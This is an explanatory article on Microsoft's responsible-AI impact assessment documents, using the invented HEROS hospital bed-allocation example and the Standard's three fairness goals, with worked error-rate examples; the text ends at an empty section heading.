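# Corporate responsible-AI assessment guides: their fairness goals, the evidence they ask for, and how product teams use them

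## What corporate assessment guides are and where they came from

A responsible-AI assessment guide is a document that a technology company gives its product teams to help them work out in writing, before they build or release an AI system, how it may affect people. "Responsible AI" is the companies' name for work meant to make AI systems fair, safe, transparent and accountable. Microsoft has published the fullest example, which consists of a guide, an accompanying form, and the internal rules that require teams to complete the form.

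Microsoft (2022) built its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* around an invented product that predicts how long each surgery patient will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. The product learns from one hospital's records of medical histories, types of surgery, lengths of stay and staffing. Before development begins, the team must write down whom the system could harm and how. The guide's examples include patients from low-income backgrounds, some of whom may have gone home early in the past because they could not afford to stay. A model that learns from their records may predict another short stay even when they are very ill, and they may lose access to a bed. The guide also notes that if the system allocates beds without staff approving each decision, a wrong prediction could set back a patient's recovery.

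Microsoft calls this written examination an impact assessment. It covers which people a system may affect, known as its stakeholders, how it may affect them, and what the team will do about it. Direct stakeholders interact with the system, like the nurses who read the predictions and the patients the predictions are about. Indirect stakeholders, such as patients' families, are affected by the system without interacting with it.

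### The kinds of document

The field has half a dozen kinds of document with similar names, but only some of them are binding.

Principles are the most general kind of guidance. Microsoft has six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Its *Principles and approach* page states the fairness principle in one sentence, "AI systems should treat all people fairly." This is uncontroversial but too general to test a product against. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) noted in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* that many organizations had published principles, but that such abstract principles are hard to put into practice.

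A company writes a standard to try to close that gap with internal rules. Microsoft (2022) divided its principles into seventeen goals in the *Responsible AI Standard, v2*. Most of the goals have numbered requirements that a team must meet, and many also have optional recommendations. The standard requires every team building an AI system to complete an impact assessment early on and get its reviewers' approval before development starts.

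The team does this on a form, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022). Much of the template is empty tables: one for stakeholders and the benefits and harms each may experience, others for the demographic groups that may need attention, and a last one for the reviewers' sign-off. A demographic group here means people who share one or more characteristics, such as age, gender or dialect.

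An assessment guide explains the template. Microsoft's contains prompts, group activities, answers to common questions and the hospital example. A team can meet the requirement without opening the guide if it completes the template properly and obtains the approvals. The guide is easy to mistake for the rulebook because it is by far the most readable of the three texts.

Checklists are shorter, and teams use them to confirm that they have considered particular points. The *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio and colleagues warns about people who belong to overlapping groups, such as those defined by race, gender and age together. A team that looks at each group separately may miss harms to people in the combined group. The Standard similarly requires teams to identify groups defined by a combination of factors as well as by a single one.

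Finally, toolkits are software. Fairlearn, an open-source Python package, lets developers measure how a model treats different groups and try to reduce the differences. Decisions about which groups to compare and how large a difference is too large belong in the assessment, because the software cannot make them.

Microsoft's documents differ in who wrote them and how binding they are. A reference guide that Microsoft issued in December 2022 describes who wrote the Standard, the template and the guide.

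| Document | Who wrote it | Who must follow it | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | The company | No one directly; they bind teams through the Standard | Yes |
| Standard | A working group of more than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists | Every team that builds an AI system | Yes, the 2022 version, without its internal links, references and examples |
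| Template | The Office of Responsible AI, with the working group's support | Every team that builds an AI system | Yes, the 2022 version |
| Assessment guide | The Office of Responsible AI, with the working group's support | No one; it is help with the template | Yes, the 2022 version |
| Checklist (*AI Fairness Checklist*) | Madaio and colleagues, with AI practitioners | No one directly; many of its elements became requirements in the Standard | Yes |
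| Toolkit (Fairlearn) | Open-source developers | No one; Microsoft recommends it where it suits the system | Yes, including the code |

### Unequal performance, allocation and representation

People may have different complaints when they call an AI system unfair. Microsoft's Standard has three fairness goals, each for a different kind of harm.

The simplest complaint is that a system works worse for some people than for others. The corresponding goal in Microsoft's second Standard is quality of service (F1), which means that a system should work similarly well for different demographic groups. When Microsoft announced the Standard in June 2022, it used speech-to-text as an example from its own business. A March 2020 academic study had found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white speakers.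 Microsoft conceded that its pre-release testing had not satisfactorily accounted for differences in how people speak. It brought in a sociolinguist and began collecting more varied recordings.

Gaps of this sort are easy to miss in an average. Suppose a speech recognizer gets 10 percent of words wrong for most speakers and 20 percent wrong for a group that supplies a tenth of the test recordings. The overall error rate is 11 percent, close to the majority's 10 percent. Disaggregated evaluation reveals the gap by measuring performance separately for each group.

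Harms of allocation occur when a system withholds resources or opportunities from some groups. For example, an automated hiring system that favors men denies jobs to women, and a bed-allocation system may deny hospital beds to the poor. Under the allocation goal (F2), a system should minimize differences between groups in who receives resources or opportunities in essential domains such as healthcare, employment and housing.

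Fair allocation is treated separately from performance because equal accuracy does not guarantee it when the records reflect an unfair situation. Extending Microsoft's hospital example a step further shows why. Suppose the low-income patients again go home early for lack of money. The system's prediction would be correct and the system would pass an accuracy test, even though the patients had a bed for less time than their illness required.

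The two harms can also occur together. The hospital system may be an example, although Microsoft's guide states that the quality-of-service harm does not apply to it. If low-income patients stay longer than the system predicts, while its predictions for other patients are accurate, the system performs worse for low-income patients as well as giving them less. A team that followed the guide's example too closely could classify the problem only as an allocation harm and never compare error rates between the groups.

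Harms of representation come from how a system portrays people, even when nobody loses a job or a hospital bed. An image-captioning system that produces the word "CEO" only for pictures of white men stereotypes both white men and other people. A system that recognizes only "male" and "female" erases people of other genders, which Microsoft also gives as a possible fault of the hospital product. The representation goal (F3) requires teams to design systems to minimize outputs that stereotype, demean or erase demographic groups.

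### The research Microsoft credits

The December 2022 reference guide lists about twenty works, from inside and outside Microsoft, that influenced the Standard. Microsoft says it also drew on internal studies of how product teams coped with proposed requirements, and followed the drafting of the European Union's AI Act.

For the evaluations under F1 and F2, the reference guide points to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), a paper by Solon Barocas and colleagues. They stress that such an evaluation involves many choices, some of which influence the results and therefore the conclusions. Two teams could thus follow the same requirement in good faith and reach different conclusions about the same product. For this reason, Barocas and colleagues urge evaluators to document their choices and the tradeoffs behind them. They also write that uncovering disparities is essential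 to responsible deployment, but that reducing them "can be a fraught task."

The fairness checklist had a more direct influence. Madaio and colleagues designed it with AI practitioners, and according to Microsoft, many of its elements became requirements of the Standard. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so Microsoft was partly taking its own researchers' advice. Madaio and colleagues had also warned that checklists "may be misused" unless they are grounded in practitioners' needs. One familiar misuse is tick-box use, in which people complete a form to satisfy a requirement without thinking through its questions. Turning a checklist into company rules does not remove that danger and may well increase it, since more people then have to complete the form whether or not they see the point.

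The documents also take parts of their structure from earlier work. The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders comes from *Value Sensitive Design*, a 2019 book by Batya Friedman and David Hendry about bringing human values into technical design. The Standard's layers, which run from principles through goals and requirements to tools, draw partly on the "VCIO model," a framework that a German group published in 2020 for turning ethical values into things people can observe.

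The reference guide has no separate entry for the distinction between allocation and representation, even though two of the three fairness goals depend on it. It also lists no work as the specific source for evaluating stereotyping, demeaning or erasing outputs. Microsoft's account therefore makes the research behind F1 and F2 easier to trace than the research behind F3.

### From principles to a redesigned Standard

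The principles date from the late 2010s. In 2018 Microsoft also commissioned an assessment of AI's effects on human rights, which helped to establish its approach, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The first version of the Standard followed in the fall of 2019, for internal use.

The working group spent about a year on the second version. Microsoft published it in June 2022 with the template and the guide, and invited comments from outsiders. The company explained that the law had not caught up with the risks of AI and that its product teams needed concrete instructions in the meantime. Publication also let people outside the company read the wording of a large firm's internal rules, which they can rarely do.

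In 2023 Microsoft added requirements for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. In 2024 and 2025 it issued further guidance on systems that remember their users, operate computers or act with growing autonomy. On September 1, 2026, it announced that it had redesigned the Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes a new structure built around models, platform services and applications, with core requirements that always apply and others for particular scenarios.

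Microsoft's 2026 transparency report summarized the new Standard but did not reproduce its text, so the 2022 documents remain the main public evidence. Unlike a summary, they let readers see what each requirement obliges a team to do, what the form has space for and which examples the company thought helpful. In March 2026 Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page still offered the Standard, the guide and the template to the public as "internal guidance."

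These documents nevertheless date from June 2022. Microsoft edited them for release, had supplemented them several times by 2025, and has since redesigned the rules they are based on. They are good evidence of what the company told its teams to do in 2022 but weaker evidence of what it tells them now, and they are not enough on their own to establish what the teams did.

### What the guides are for

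There are three main views of what these guides are for. Some see them as part of a system of binding requirements, in which a team must complete its assessment and get approval before going ahead. Others see them as prompts for reflection, valuable because they make a team think about people it would otherwise have overlooked. Critics see them as self-assessment without outside accountability, because the company both sets the questions and judges the answers.

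## How a product team completes an assessment

The invented hospital product in Microsoft's guide is called the Hospital Employee and Resource Optimization System (HEROS). Microsoft gives it two intended uses, meaning uses that the team designs and tests for: allocating beds in the hospital's recovery wing and automatically scheduling nurses' shifts. Most of the guide's examples concern bed allocation.

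### Timing and layout

Microsoft's Standard requires teams to do the assessment early, typically while they are defining what the product is for (A1.1), and to get all required approvals before development (A1.2). Teams must update the assessment and have it reviewed again at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before the product moves to a new release stage, such as from a limited preview to general sale (A1.3).

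A team that starts early can still change its plans easily, but it has no test results yet. Many of its answers are therefore forecasts, and several of the guide's prompts about evidence are in the future tense. HEROS is a less clear example of an early assessment, because the guide describes a model already trained on one hospital's records. A real team that trained its model before completing the assessment would arguably have broken A1.2.

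Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* calls the assessment the "main driving force" in the Standard. To meet many of the Standard's requirements, the team must record information in the template, which has five parts.

| Part | What the team records | Where the guide calls for group work | Short or copied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System information | What the product is, who will use it, where, and for what | Listing and sorting uses | Names, dates, places and languages |
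| 2. Intended uses (one copy for each use) | Fitness for purpose, stakeholders, benefits and harms, fairness, four scales | Stakeholders, benefits and harms; fairness | An "X" on each scale; "N/A" for goals that do not apply; stakeholders copied from an earlier table |
| 3. Adverse impact | Uses to restrict or avoid, limitations, failure, misuse | The whole part | "Yes" or "No" for each Sensitive Use trigger |
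| 4. Data requirements | What data the product needs and whether existing data are suitable | None | "N/A" if the team will not use existing data |
| 5. Summary of impact | Each harm and its mitigation, the goals that apply, sign-off | Harms and mitigations | Mitigation text pasted from the guide; "Yes" or "No" for each goal |

Microsoft advises teams to hold at least one session for each group activity, invite colleagues with different expertise and write down the highlights. Its guide does not list the data part or the argument that the product works among the parts that need teamwork, so one person could write both alone and still follow the advice.

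### Describing the product and sorting its uses

In Part 1, the team first enters its name, the authors, the people who will review the assessment, and planned dates for stages from planning to retirement. It then describes the product in plain language for a reader who has a basic understanding of AI but has never seen this system. The prompts under "purpose" cover who the user is, how that person does the task today, what value the product should deliver, and how it improves on the present situation. The HEROS team, for example, would have to explain how staff allocate beds without the system.

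The first group activity is to list every way someone could use the product, "no matter how outlandish." The imaginary HEROS team lists five uses and sorts them.

| Possible use of HEROS | Category |
|---|---|
| Hospital staff allocate recovery-wing beds to surgery patients | Intended use |
| Administrators schedule shifts | Intended use |
| Staff deny patients treatment because HEROS predicts a busy hospital | Unsupported use |
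| Insurers deny benefits for stays longer than HEROS predicted | Unsupported use |
| Staff hack into HEROS to change nurses' shifts | Misuse |

For each intended use, the team must state who uses the system, for what task, and where. An unsupported use is either a reasonably foreseeable use that the team has not designed or evaluated the system for, or a use that Microsoft recommends customers avoid. Misuse covers honest mistakes as well as hacking and deliberate harm.

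How the team categorizes a use determines how much analysis it receives. Each intended use gets its own copy of part 2, with a full table of stakeholders and harms. For an unsupported use, the template only provides a box in part 3 to name it. An insurer that refuses to pay for a long stay could seriously harm a patient, but the form does not require the team to work out who would be harmed and how. The team may still consider this harm, because one of the guide's harm prompts uses denial of treatment as an example.

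Teams that build platform technology, which customers can adapt to many settings, can list just one or a few example uses. This keeps the form manageable but omits most of what customers eventually do with the platform.

The team then checks every use on its list, including unsupported ones, against two sets of company rules. One set covers Restricted Uses, which are subject to specific limits on development or deployment. The Office of Responsible AI, the central team that sets Microsoft's AI policies, defines these uses and updates the Restricted Uses list periodically, so teams must consult that list each time. The published guide does not include it.

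A Sensitive Use is one that calls for a report to the same office. In the template, Microsoft gives three triggers:

- The use or misuse of the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, including access to healthcare, credit, housing or a job.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury.
- It could restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

The HEROS team finds no Restricted Uses but classifies all five uses as Sensitive Uses. The guide does not match each use to a trigger, though bed allocation plainly affects access to healthcare. HEROS would still count as a Sensitive Use under the current rules, since Microsoft gave "systems that prioritize access to healthcare services" as an example of the first trigger in 2026. Teams record these answers at the end of part 3, but they should report a Sensitive Use as early as possible.

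Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an online training unit, describes one such report and what followed. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee reported all three uses. The local "Responsible AI Champ," an employee who promotes the company's rules and advises colleagues on them, assessed the risks with the Office of Responsible AI, the account teams and the customer. They then referred the cases to a working group of experts.

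The working group declined to support use in traffic stops because the technology was not mature enough to prevent harm when it made mistakes, and the customer dropped the idea. It allowed a trial version for the prisons on the condition that the customer keep people in control of the system, train its staff and come back to Microsoft before deploying it more widely. The decision depended on how the technology would be used, which is a good reason to sort the uses before anything else.

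### Evidence that the product works

Part 2 begins with fitness for purpose, meaning whether the system solves the problem posed by its intended use. The guide's prompts cover how people solve the problem now, why this system would be better than other approaches, and what its outputs represent and how realistically.

Microsoft gives examples of products that would fail the fit-for-purpose requirements. A spelling checker that learned from American English may not suit other varieties of English. Detecting a smile is not the same as detecting emotion, which is an internal state. Software that estimates age from a face is unsuitable for checking whether a customer is old enough to buy controlled substances, even if a rough estimate would be good enough for another purpose. When it announced the Standard, Microsoft said it needed to carefully analyze every system claimed to infer people's emotional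 states, and that the fit-for-purpose requirements help it assess the validity of those systems at the start.

The HEROS team would likewise have to explain why predictions from records of past stays are a sound basis for allocating beds, since some stays, such as those of the low-income patients, may have been shorter than the patients needed.

The guide lists several kinds of acceptable evidence:

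- conversations with stakeholders, such as experts' comments on proposed concepts and designs;
- systematic research with stakeholders, including focus groups, user panels, ethnographic studies, shadowing, repeated concept tests, surveys and experiments;
- marketing reports or trend analyses;
- system analytics;
- other data sources.

The kinds of evidence the guide accepts differ greatly in strength. By shadowing nurses, the HEROS team could learn how they assign beds and where a prediction might help. A marketing report could show that hospitals would buy such a product. Neither would show that the predictions are accurate or that patients are better off. For that, the team would need something like an experiment comparing wards with and without HEROS. The guide does not rank the kinds of evidence or match them to the questions they can answer, and almost anything counts as "other data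 sources", so a team could fill this box with evidence of demand.

The Standard is stricter about the steps that follow. The team must describe how well each model's inputs and outputs represent the concepts behind them, choose performance measures, and set the levels the system should reach before release (release criteria). It must then run the evaluations, document the results and give customers evidence for each intended use. If later evidence refutes a use, A3.7 requires the team to respond, for example by withdrawing the use from customer materials and warning current customers, or by discontinuing the system. The guide's weak list matters most at the beginning, when reviewers decide whether development should go ahead.

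### Stakeholders and potential harms

Microsoft calls the table of stakeholders, benefits and harms one of the most important elements of the assessment. The guide has ten prompts for filling it in, six for direct stakeholders and four for indirect ones, and recommends finding at least one stakeholder for each prompt.

| Stakeholder prompt | Who belongs here | Example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
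| End user (direct) | People who operate the system or interpret its outputs | Nurses and administrative staff |
| Evaluation or decision subject (direct) | People the system monitors or makes predictions about | Surgery patients |
| Oversight and control team (direct) | People who manage the system or can discontinue it | Hospital administrators and their development team |
| System owner or deployer (direct) | People who decide whether to use the system for a task | Hospital administrators |
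| System builder or developer (direct) | People who design and develop the system | The product team |
| Malicious actor (direct) | People who may misuse the system on purpose | Hackers |
| Community (indirect) | Communities that short- or long-term use may affect | Communities with low digital literacy |
| Associated party (indirect) | People with an interest through their ties to another stakeholder | Family members |
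| Bystander (indirect) | People near the system | Passers-by |
| Regulator or civil society organization (indirect) | Bodies that may want regulation or worry about compliance | Government health entities |

The guide describes how the HEROS team discusses the first two prompts. One member suggests that patients are the end users. A colleague replies that the staff are, because they operate the system, and the others agree. The team first lists nurses and administrative staff separately, then merges them into "hospital staff" because both groups read the predictions and allocate beds.

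The team considers scheduled and emergency surgery patients separately. Scheduled surgery brings a steady stream of similar cases in a routine setting, so predictions for those patients are more accurate. Emergency patients have more varied illnesses and injuries, sometimes arrive without a medical history, and are treated by staff who may be under more stress. By asking who the patients are, the team discovers that the product is less accurate for emergency patients, which an average over all surgery patients could hide.

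The assessment is less convincing on past patients. The team leaves them out because their records are anonymous and the finished system cannot affect them, but the guide's definition of direct stakeholders includes "data subjects," the people whose data a system uses, and HEROS could not exist without these patients' records.

The team next takes one stakeholder at a time and writes down benefits, then harms. For scheduled surgery patients, the benefits are that they know better how long they will be in hospital and can arrange childcare or house sitting. Harms are harder to think of, so the guide supplies thirteen prompts that correspond to goals in the Standard. Several produce harms to these same patients:

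- **Intelligibility:** Staff who misread a prediction could give a patient a bed for too short a time.
- **Data:** A model that learned from all types of hospital stay may not represent scheduled surgery accurately.
- **Failure:** A major outage could leave the hospital without predictions in an emergency.
- **Monitoring:** Hospital practices may change over time and make the model less accurate.

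The guide has no such prompts for accessibility, privacy or security, and refers teams to other company rules instead. This division makes sense inside a large firm, but the HEROS example doesn't include a data leak among its harms, even though HEROS runs on medical histories and a leak of those records is among the most obvious ways it could hurt a patient.

The team next names the stakeholders for four goals on human oversight and transparency. It may copy these from the table it has just completed. The HEROS team can enter "N/A" for the goal on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, since HEROS does not impersonate anyone. The team then considers which demographic groups need attention under each of the three fairness goals.

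### Four scales with one answer each

Part 2 ends with four tables in which the team marks one description with an "X."

- **Technology readiness** has five levels, from AI supported only by basic research to a complete system that already runs in production for all its intended uses.
- **Task complexity** has three, from simple tasks such as checking spelling to complex ones such as generating prose.
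- **Role of humans** has five, from people who only respond to system alerts to people who must approve an output before anything happens.
- **Deployment environment complexity** has three, from a controlled research setting to an open and unpredictable one such as a social media platform.

Microsoft does not give the answers for HEROS. The team would have to choose between two similar-looking descriptions of the role of humans: the system goes ahead unless a reviewer intervenes, or it waits until a person approves. If a nurse is too busy to look at the screen, HEROS assigns the bed under the first description but not under the second.

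The marks are not scored, and the template attaches no consequence to any of them. They inform the reviewers, but the tables have no space for the team's reasons. The marks also record how the team designed the system, which may differ from how people use it. For example, a system can meet the strictest description on the scale even if a nurse approves every suggestion without reading it. To address this risk, the Standard separately requires teams to help users stay aware of "automation bias," the tendency to rely too much on a system's outputs, and to test human oversight in realistic conditions with a near-final version.

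### Failure, misuse and data

For part 3, the guide encourages the team to think like a hacker, to consider what a non-expert might assume about the system, and to imagine a very negative news story about it. The team then describes known limitations, predictable failures and possible misuse, and considers whether the consequences differ for marginalized groups.

Here the guide switches its example from HEROS to a system that blocks suspicious websites. If this system blocks a legitimate site by mistake, users lose access and the owner loses traffic. If it lets a dangerous site through, users see malicious content, and the effects could be worse for minors. As for misuse, malicious actors could learn to evade the system, and a website owner could trigger warnings on a competitor's site.

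The template's terms "false positive" and "false negative" suit a system that gives yes-or-no answers. HEROS predicts a length of time, so its team would have to translate these terms into predictions that are too long or too short. The guide covers both errors under its reliability prompt. A patient who stays too long may put their job at risk, and one who leaves too soon may not recover fully.

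The Standard requires a plan for each predictable failure that is likely to harm someone. The team should design the system to avoid the failure where possible. Otherwise, the team must build a fallback and estimate how long people will need to start using it. If HEROS went down, the fallback might be a procedure for allocating beds by hand. The team must also plan for unpredicted failures, including how quickly it could turn off a feature or return the whole system to an earlier version.

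Part 4 contains two boxes. In the first, the team states what data the system needs, given its uses, its stakeholders and the places where it will operate. In the second, the team assesses whether any existing data are suitable. The guide explains each box in one sentence, without an example, but elsewhere it mentions a system that predicts hospital stays from UK data and would need retraining before use in other countries. HEROS learned from a single hospital's data, so its team would have reason to ask whether it needs retraining before use at another hospital, even one in the same city.

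### Linking each harm to a mitigation

In part 5, the team gathers all the harms it has described into one table. For each harm, it answers a set of prompts based on the Standard's goals. When the answer is yes, the guide instructs the team to "copy and paste the mitigation text" for that goal into the second column. The team writes its own plan in the third column. If no goal fits, the team has to devise a mitigation itself.

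For example, the HEROS team might enter that an automatic allocation could harm a patient's recovery. The matching goal is human oversight and control. According to the pasted text, the team can mitigate the harm by modifying the system so that the people responsible can understand and fulfill their oversight duties. In the third column, the team might write that HEROS will hold every allocation until a nurse confirms it.

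Copying links each harm to requirements that the team must meet, and it gives reviewers the same wording in every assessment. But the copied text creates no new safeguard. Nine of the Standard's seventeen goals, including human oversight, apply to every AI system, so the HEROS team would have had to meet that goal even if it had not identified the harm. Many of the copied passages also begin "This harm is mitigated by," which makes a row look finished before development has begun.

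Only the third column shows whether the team has made a decision. The guide's only example row covers a fairness harm, and much of its third column repeats the pasted text with the name of the affected group added. Teams that copy this example could fill in the whole table but record few design choices.

After recording the harms, the team marks "Yes" or "No" for whether each of the seventeen goals applies. It must explain a "No" for any transparency or fairness goal. For every goal marked "Yes", the team commits to meeting the requirements during development.

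### Who signs off

The team names its reviewers in part 1, following the compliance process of its part of the company. According to the template, the "PM" (product or program manager) should, at a minimum, verify that the assessment is complete. The team must also get any other approvals its organization requires.

The sign-off table has columns for each reviewer's role and name, the date, comments, and confirmation that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team." The template does not require reviewers to confirm that the list of harms is complete, that the evidence is adequate or that the mitigations will work. Reviewers can raise such points in their comments and withhold approval, but neither the template nor the guide gives them criteria for doing so, so two divisions could hold similar products to different standards. Because HEROS is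 a Sensitive Use, its team would also have to follow any further requirements from the Office of Responsible AI.

Microsoft's article *Responsible AI* describes how teams in the company's own IT department complete an assessment. A team registers its AI system in an online portal during the design phase and names the champion who should review it. Certain answers, such as a plan to publish the tool externally, trigger extra requirements. Before launch, the team goes through a "release assessment," in which experts in security, privacy and other fields review sensitive cases and those that involve generative AI.

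In this account, the team supplies detailed documentation of potential harms and mitigations at the release assessment. Under the 2022 rules, that work comes before development. The account and the rules are compatible if teams write a first assessment early and expand it later. But if the early form is only a registration, a team may not examine the harms closely until the product is nearly finished and changes are expensive.

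### Updates and later versions

The assessment stays open after approval. If a hospital wanted to use HEROS in its maternity ward, the team would have to decide whether the existing system could support the new use, needed more work, or should not be used that way. Before supporting the use, the team would evaluate the system for it, add it to the assessment and update the information for customers. If the team refused, it would tell customers that the use was unsupported. If a system stops meeting a target after launch that the team must keep checking, the team has to consult the reviewers on a plan to close the gap.

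Other organizations can use the form too. *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, released under New Zealand's Official Information Act, uses the June 2022 template. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a separate format that refers to the same Standard, opens with a warning that an assessment "cannot certify or attest to the complete safety or fairness" of a system. The 2022 template has no such warning beside its signatures.

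By April 2025, Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) listed impact assessments among several ways to find risks, including customer feedback and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults. The report kept the categories of restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) announced an internal tool that puts the Standard's documentation requirements in one place.

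Microsoft's 2026 report describes a further change for generative AI. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that fit their product. This helps people who are not experts in AI risk, and it depends less on a team's imagination than an open brainstorm does. It also gives more influence to whoever writes the routing rules, because a risk that no question covers may never lead to a requirement. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to make sure the assessments suit the product.

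## The three fairness goals and the evidence they require

The impact assessment records which demographic groups may be at risk, and the team takes measurements later, during development. Microsoft's 2022 Standard, which the company has since redesigned, specifies how a team must plan, run and report these measurements.

### When each goal applies

Quality of service (F1) applies when a system might serve some demographic groups better than others and Microsoft could remedy the difference by building the system differently. The second condition narrows the goal and requires a team to judge whether a difference is fixable before measuring one. For example, a team that wrongly attributed a possible difference to customers' microphones could mark F1 as not applicable, though it would have to explain why in writing.

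Allocation (F2) applies to systems whose outputs directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in seven domains: finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare. Criminal justice is not on the list, so F2 would not cover a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, although such tools are a standard subject of fairness research. The tool would still count as a Sensitive Use because it could affect someone's legal position.

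Representation (F3) applies when a system's outputs describe, depict or otherwise represent people, cultures or society. Image generators and captioning tools are clear cases.

One product can fall under all three goals. For example, if a hiring assistant transcribes video interviews, ranks the candidates and writes a short profile of each, its team would need to test the transcripts under F1, the ranking under F2 and the profiles under F3.

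### The requirements in sequence

F1 and F2 each have nine requirements, and F3 has seven.

| Step | Quality of service (F1) | Allocation (F2) | Representation (F3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose groups | Groups at risk of worse service, by single and combined factors | Groups at risk of a different impact, by single and combined factors | Groups at risk of stereotyping, demeaning or erasing outputs, by single and combined factors |
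| Check data | Assess how well each data set includes the groups, and collect data to close gaps | Same as F1 | No requirement |
| Plan the evaluation | Choose system components, metrics and test data | Same as F1 | Choose components and write a plan |
| Set release criteria | Any minimum performance level for all groups, and a maximum difference between groups | A maximum difference between groups' allocation rates | No requirement |
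| Test | Evaluate against the criteria | Evaluate against the criteria | Evaluate according to the plan |
| Redesign | Improve results for groups below the minimum, and minimize differences | Minimize differences in allocation rates | Minimize the potential for harmful outputs |
| Record "justifiable factors" | Factors behind missed minimums and remaining differences | Factors behind remaining differences | No requirement |
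| Publish what remains | Groups that may miss the minimum, differences that may exceed the maximum, and the factors | Any remaining differences, and the factors | The risks to the groups |

For each goal, the team must also document its results before release and decide how often to repeat the evaluation afterward.

The choice of groups affects the rest of the assessment because a team will not find a gap between groups it never compares. The groups do not have to be legal categories. For F1, Microsoft's guide gives the example of people who use a supported language as their second language or speak a less common variety of it.

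Combined factors matter because differences between groups defined by two factors can cancel out when each factor is examined separately. Suppose a speech recognizer gets 18 percent of words wrong for younger men and older women, but only 6 percent wrong for older men and younger women, and that the test includes equal numbers of each. The error rate is then 12 percent for men, for women, for younger people and for older people. A team that looked at gender and age separately would miss the gap of 12 percentage points between the combined groups.

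Combining factors also increases the number of groups to compare. Four dialects, three age bands and two genders make nine groups when a team takes one factor at a time, but 24 when it combines all three. If the team has 2,400 test recordings, each combined group has 100 on average, and the largest gap among 24 such small groups will often be partly due to chance. The Standard requires teams to prioritize groups, which keeps the work manageable, but its fairness goals do not mention sample sizes or margins of error.

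### Setting release criteria for quality of service

Each team sets its own release criteria, as the Standard does not specify how good a system must be or how large a gap is acceptable. Under F1, every team must set a target maximum difference between groups for each metric. A minimum performance target is optional, since F1 refers to "any target minimum performance level for all groups."

The following example uses invented numbers. A team building a speech recognizer decides that no group's word error rate should exceed 15 percent and that no two groups' rates should differ by more than 5 percentage points. It then tests the recognizer on three groups.

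| Group (invented) | Word error rate | Within the 15% ceiling? | Gap from group A | Within the 5-point maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | Yes | None | Yes |
| B | 12% | Yes | 4 points | Yes |
| C | 18% | No | 10 points | No |

Group C fails both requirements, and its error rate is also 6 points higher than group B's. If the team lowers C's error rate to 15 percent, C will meet the ceiling but still be 7 points above A. C has to reach 13 percent to meet both requirements if A stays at 8 percent.

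The team could also meet both criteria by making the product worse for group A. Error rates of 10, 12 and 15 percent would pass, even though group A's rate would have risen by 2 points. The minimum performance level limits this kind of leveling down by capping the error rate. Without it, a team could satisfy the maximum difference by giving every group an 18 percent error rate, so the minimum is worth setting even though it is optional.

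A team that misses its criteria must reconsider the model's training data, features, objective and training algorithm. The Standard warns that reducing differences may appear to affect overall performance and that "it is seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs." It directs teams to consult their attorney about their approach, including how to identify and document the tradeoffs.

Missing the release criteria does not automatically stop a release. If a gap remains after redesign, F1 requires the team to record any justifiable factors and inform customers. The human oversight goal is stricter, because it requires a team that misses the criteria to work out a plan with its reviewers for managing the gap. F1 has no equivalent step before release, although the Office of Responsible AI can impose extra requirements on a Sensitive Use.

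### Absolute and relative gaps

A team may state its maximum difference in absolute or relative terms, and the two can lead to opposite results. Suppose a recognizer gets 2 percent of words wrong for one group and 1 percent wrong for another. The absolute gap is one percentage point, so the recognizer would pass with a 5-point maximum. But the first group's error rate is twice the second's, so the recognizer would fail if the team had set a maximum ratio of 1.5.

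At high error rates, the results can reverse. For example, error rates of 45 and 30 percent would meet the 1.5-times limit, but they are 15 percentage points apart.

Relative gaps also depend on whether the team counts failures or successes. An error rate of 2 percent is twice an error rate of 1 percent, but the corresponding accuracy rates, 98 and 99 percent, differ by only about 1 percent. A team could therefore make the same gap look much smaller by reporting accuracy instead of errors.

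The right measure depends on how the product is used. A one-point difference hardly matters to someone dictating a shopping list, but in a thousand-word medical note it means 20 wrong words instead of 10, any of which might be the name of a drug. Reviewers can check a team's reasoning if the team explains its choice by how errors affect users, but the Standard only requires the team to document the target.

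### What counts as a justifiable factor

F1 gives background noise for speech recognition and image resolution for face recognition as examples of justifiable factors. The Standard calls these "circumstantial and other operational factors" and requires teams to identify any that explain why a minimum was missed or a difference remains. It does not explain what makes a factor justifiable rather than merely explanatory.

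Suppose the invented recognizer has an error rate of 6 percent in quiet places and 20 percent in noisy ones, regardless of who is speaking. Group A makes one-seventh of its recordings in noisy places, group B three-sevenths and group C six-sevenths. These proportions produce the table's error rates of 8, 12 and 18 percent. Noise accounts for the entire gap between the groups, and the team could truthfully record it as the explanation.

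But the recognizer still gets 18 percent of group C's words wrong, and people in that group may work in kitchens or on building sites and have no quieter place to talk. The team could reduce the gap by improving recognition in noisy places. If it cut the error rate there from 20 to 13 percent, the three groups would have rates of 7, 9 and 12 percent, and the recognizer would meet both criteria. A factor is a weak justification for leaving a gap in place if the team could have designed for it, so the team should look for such factors before it finishes redesigning, although the Standard lists that step afterward.

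### The speech-recognition study

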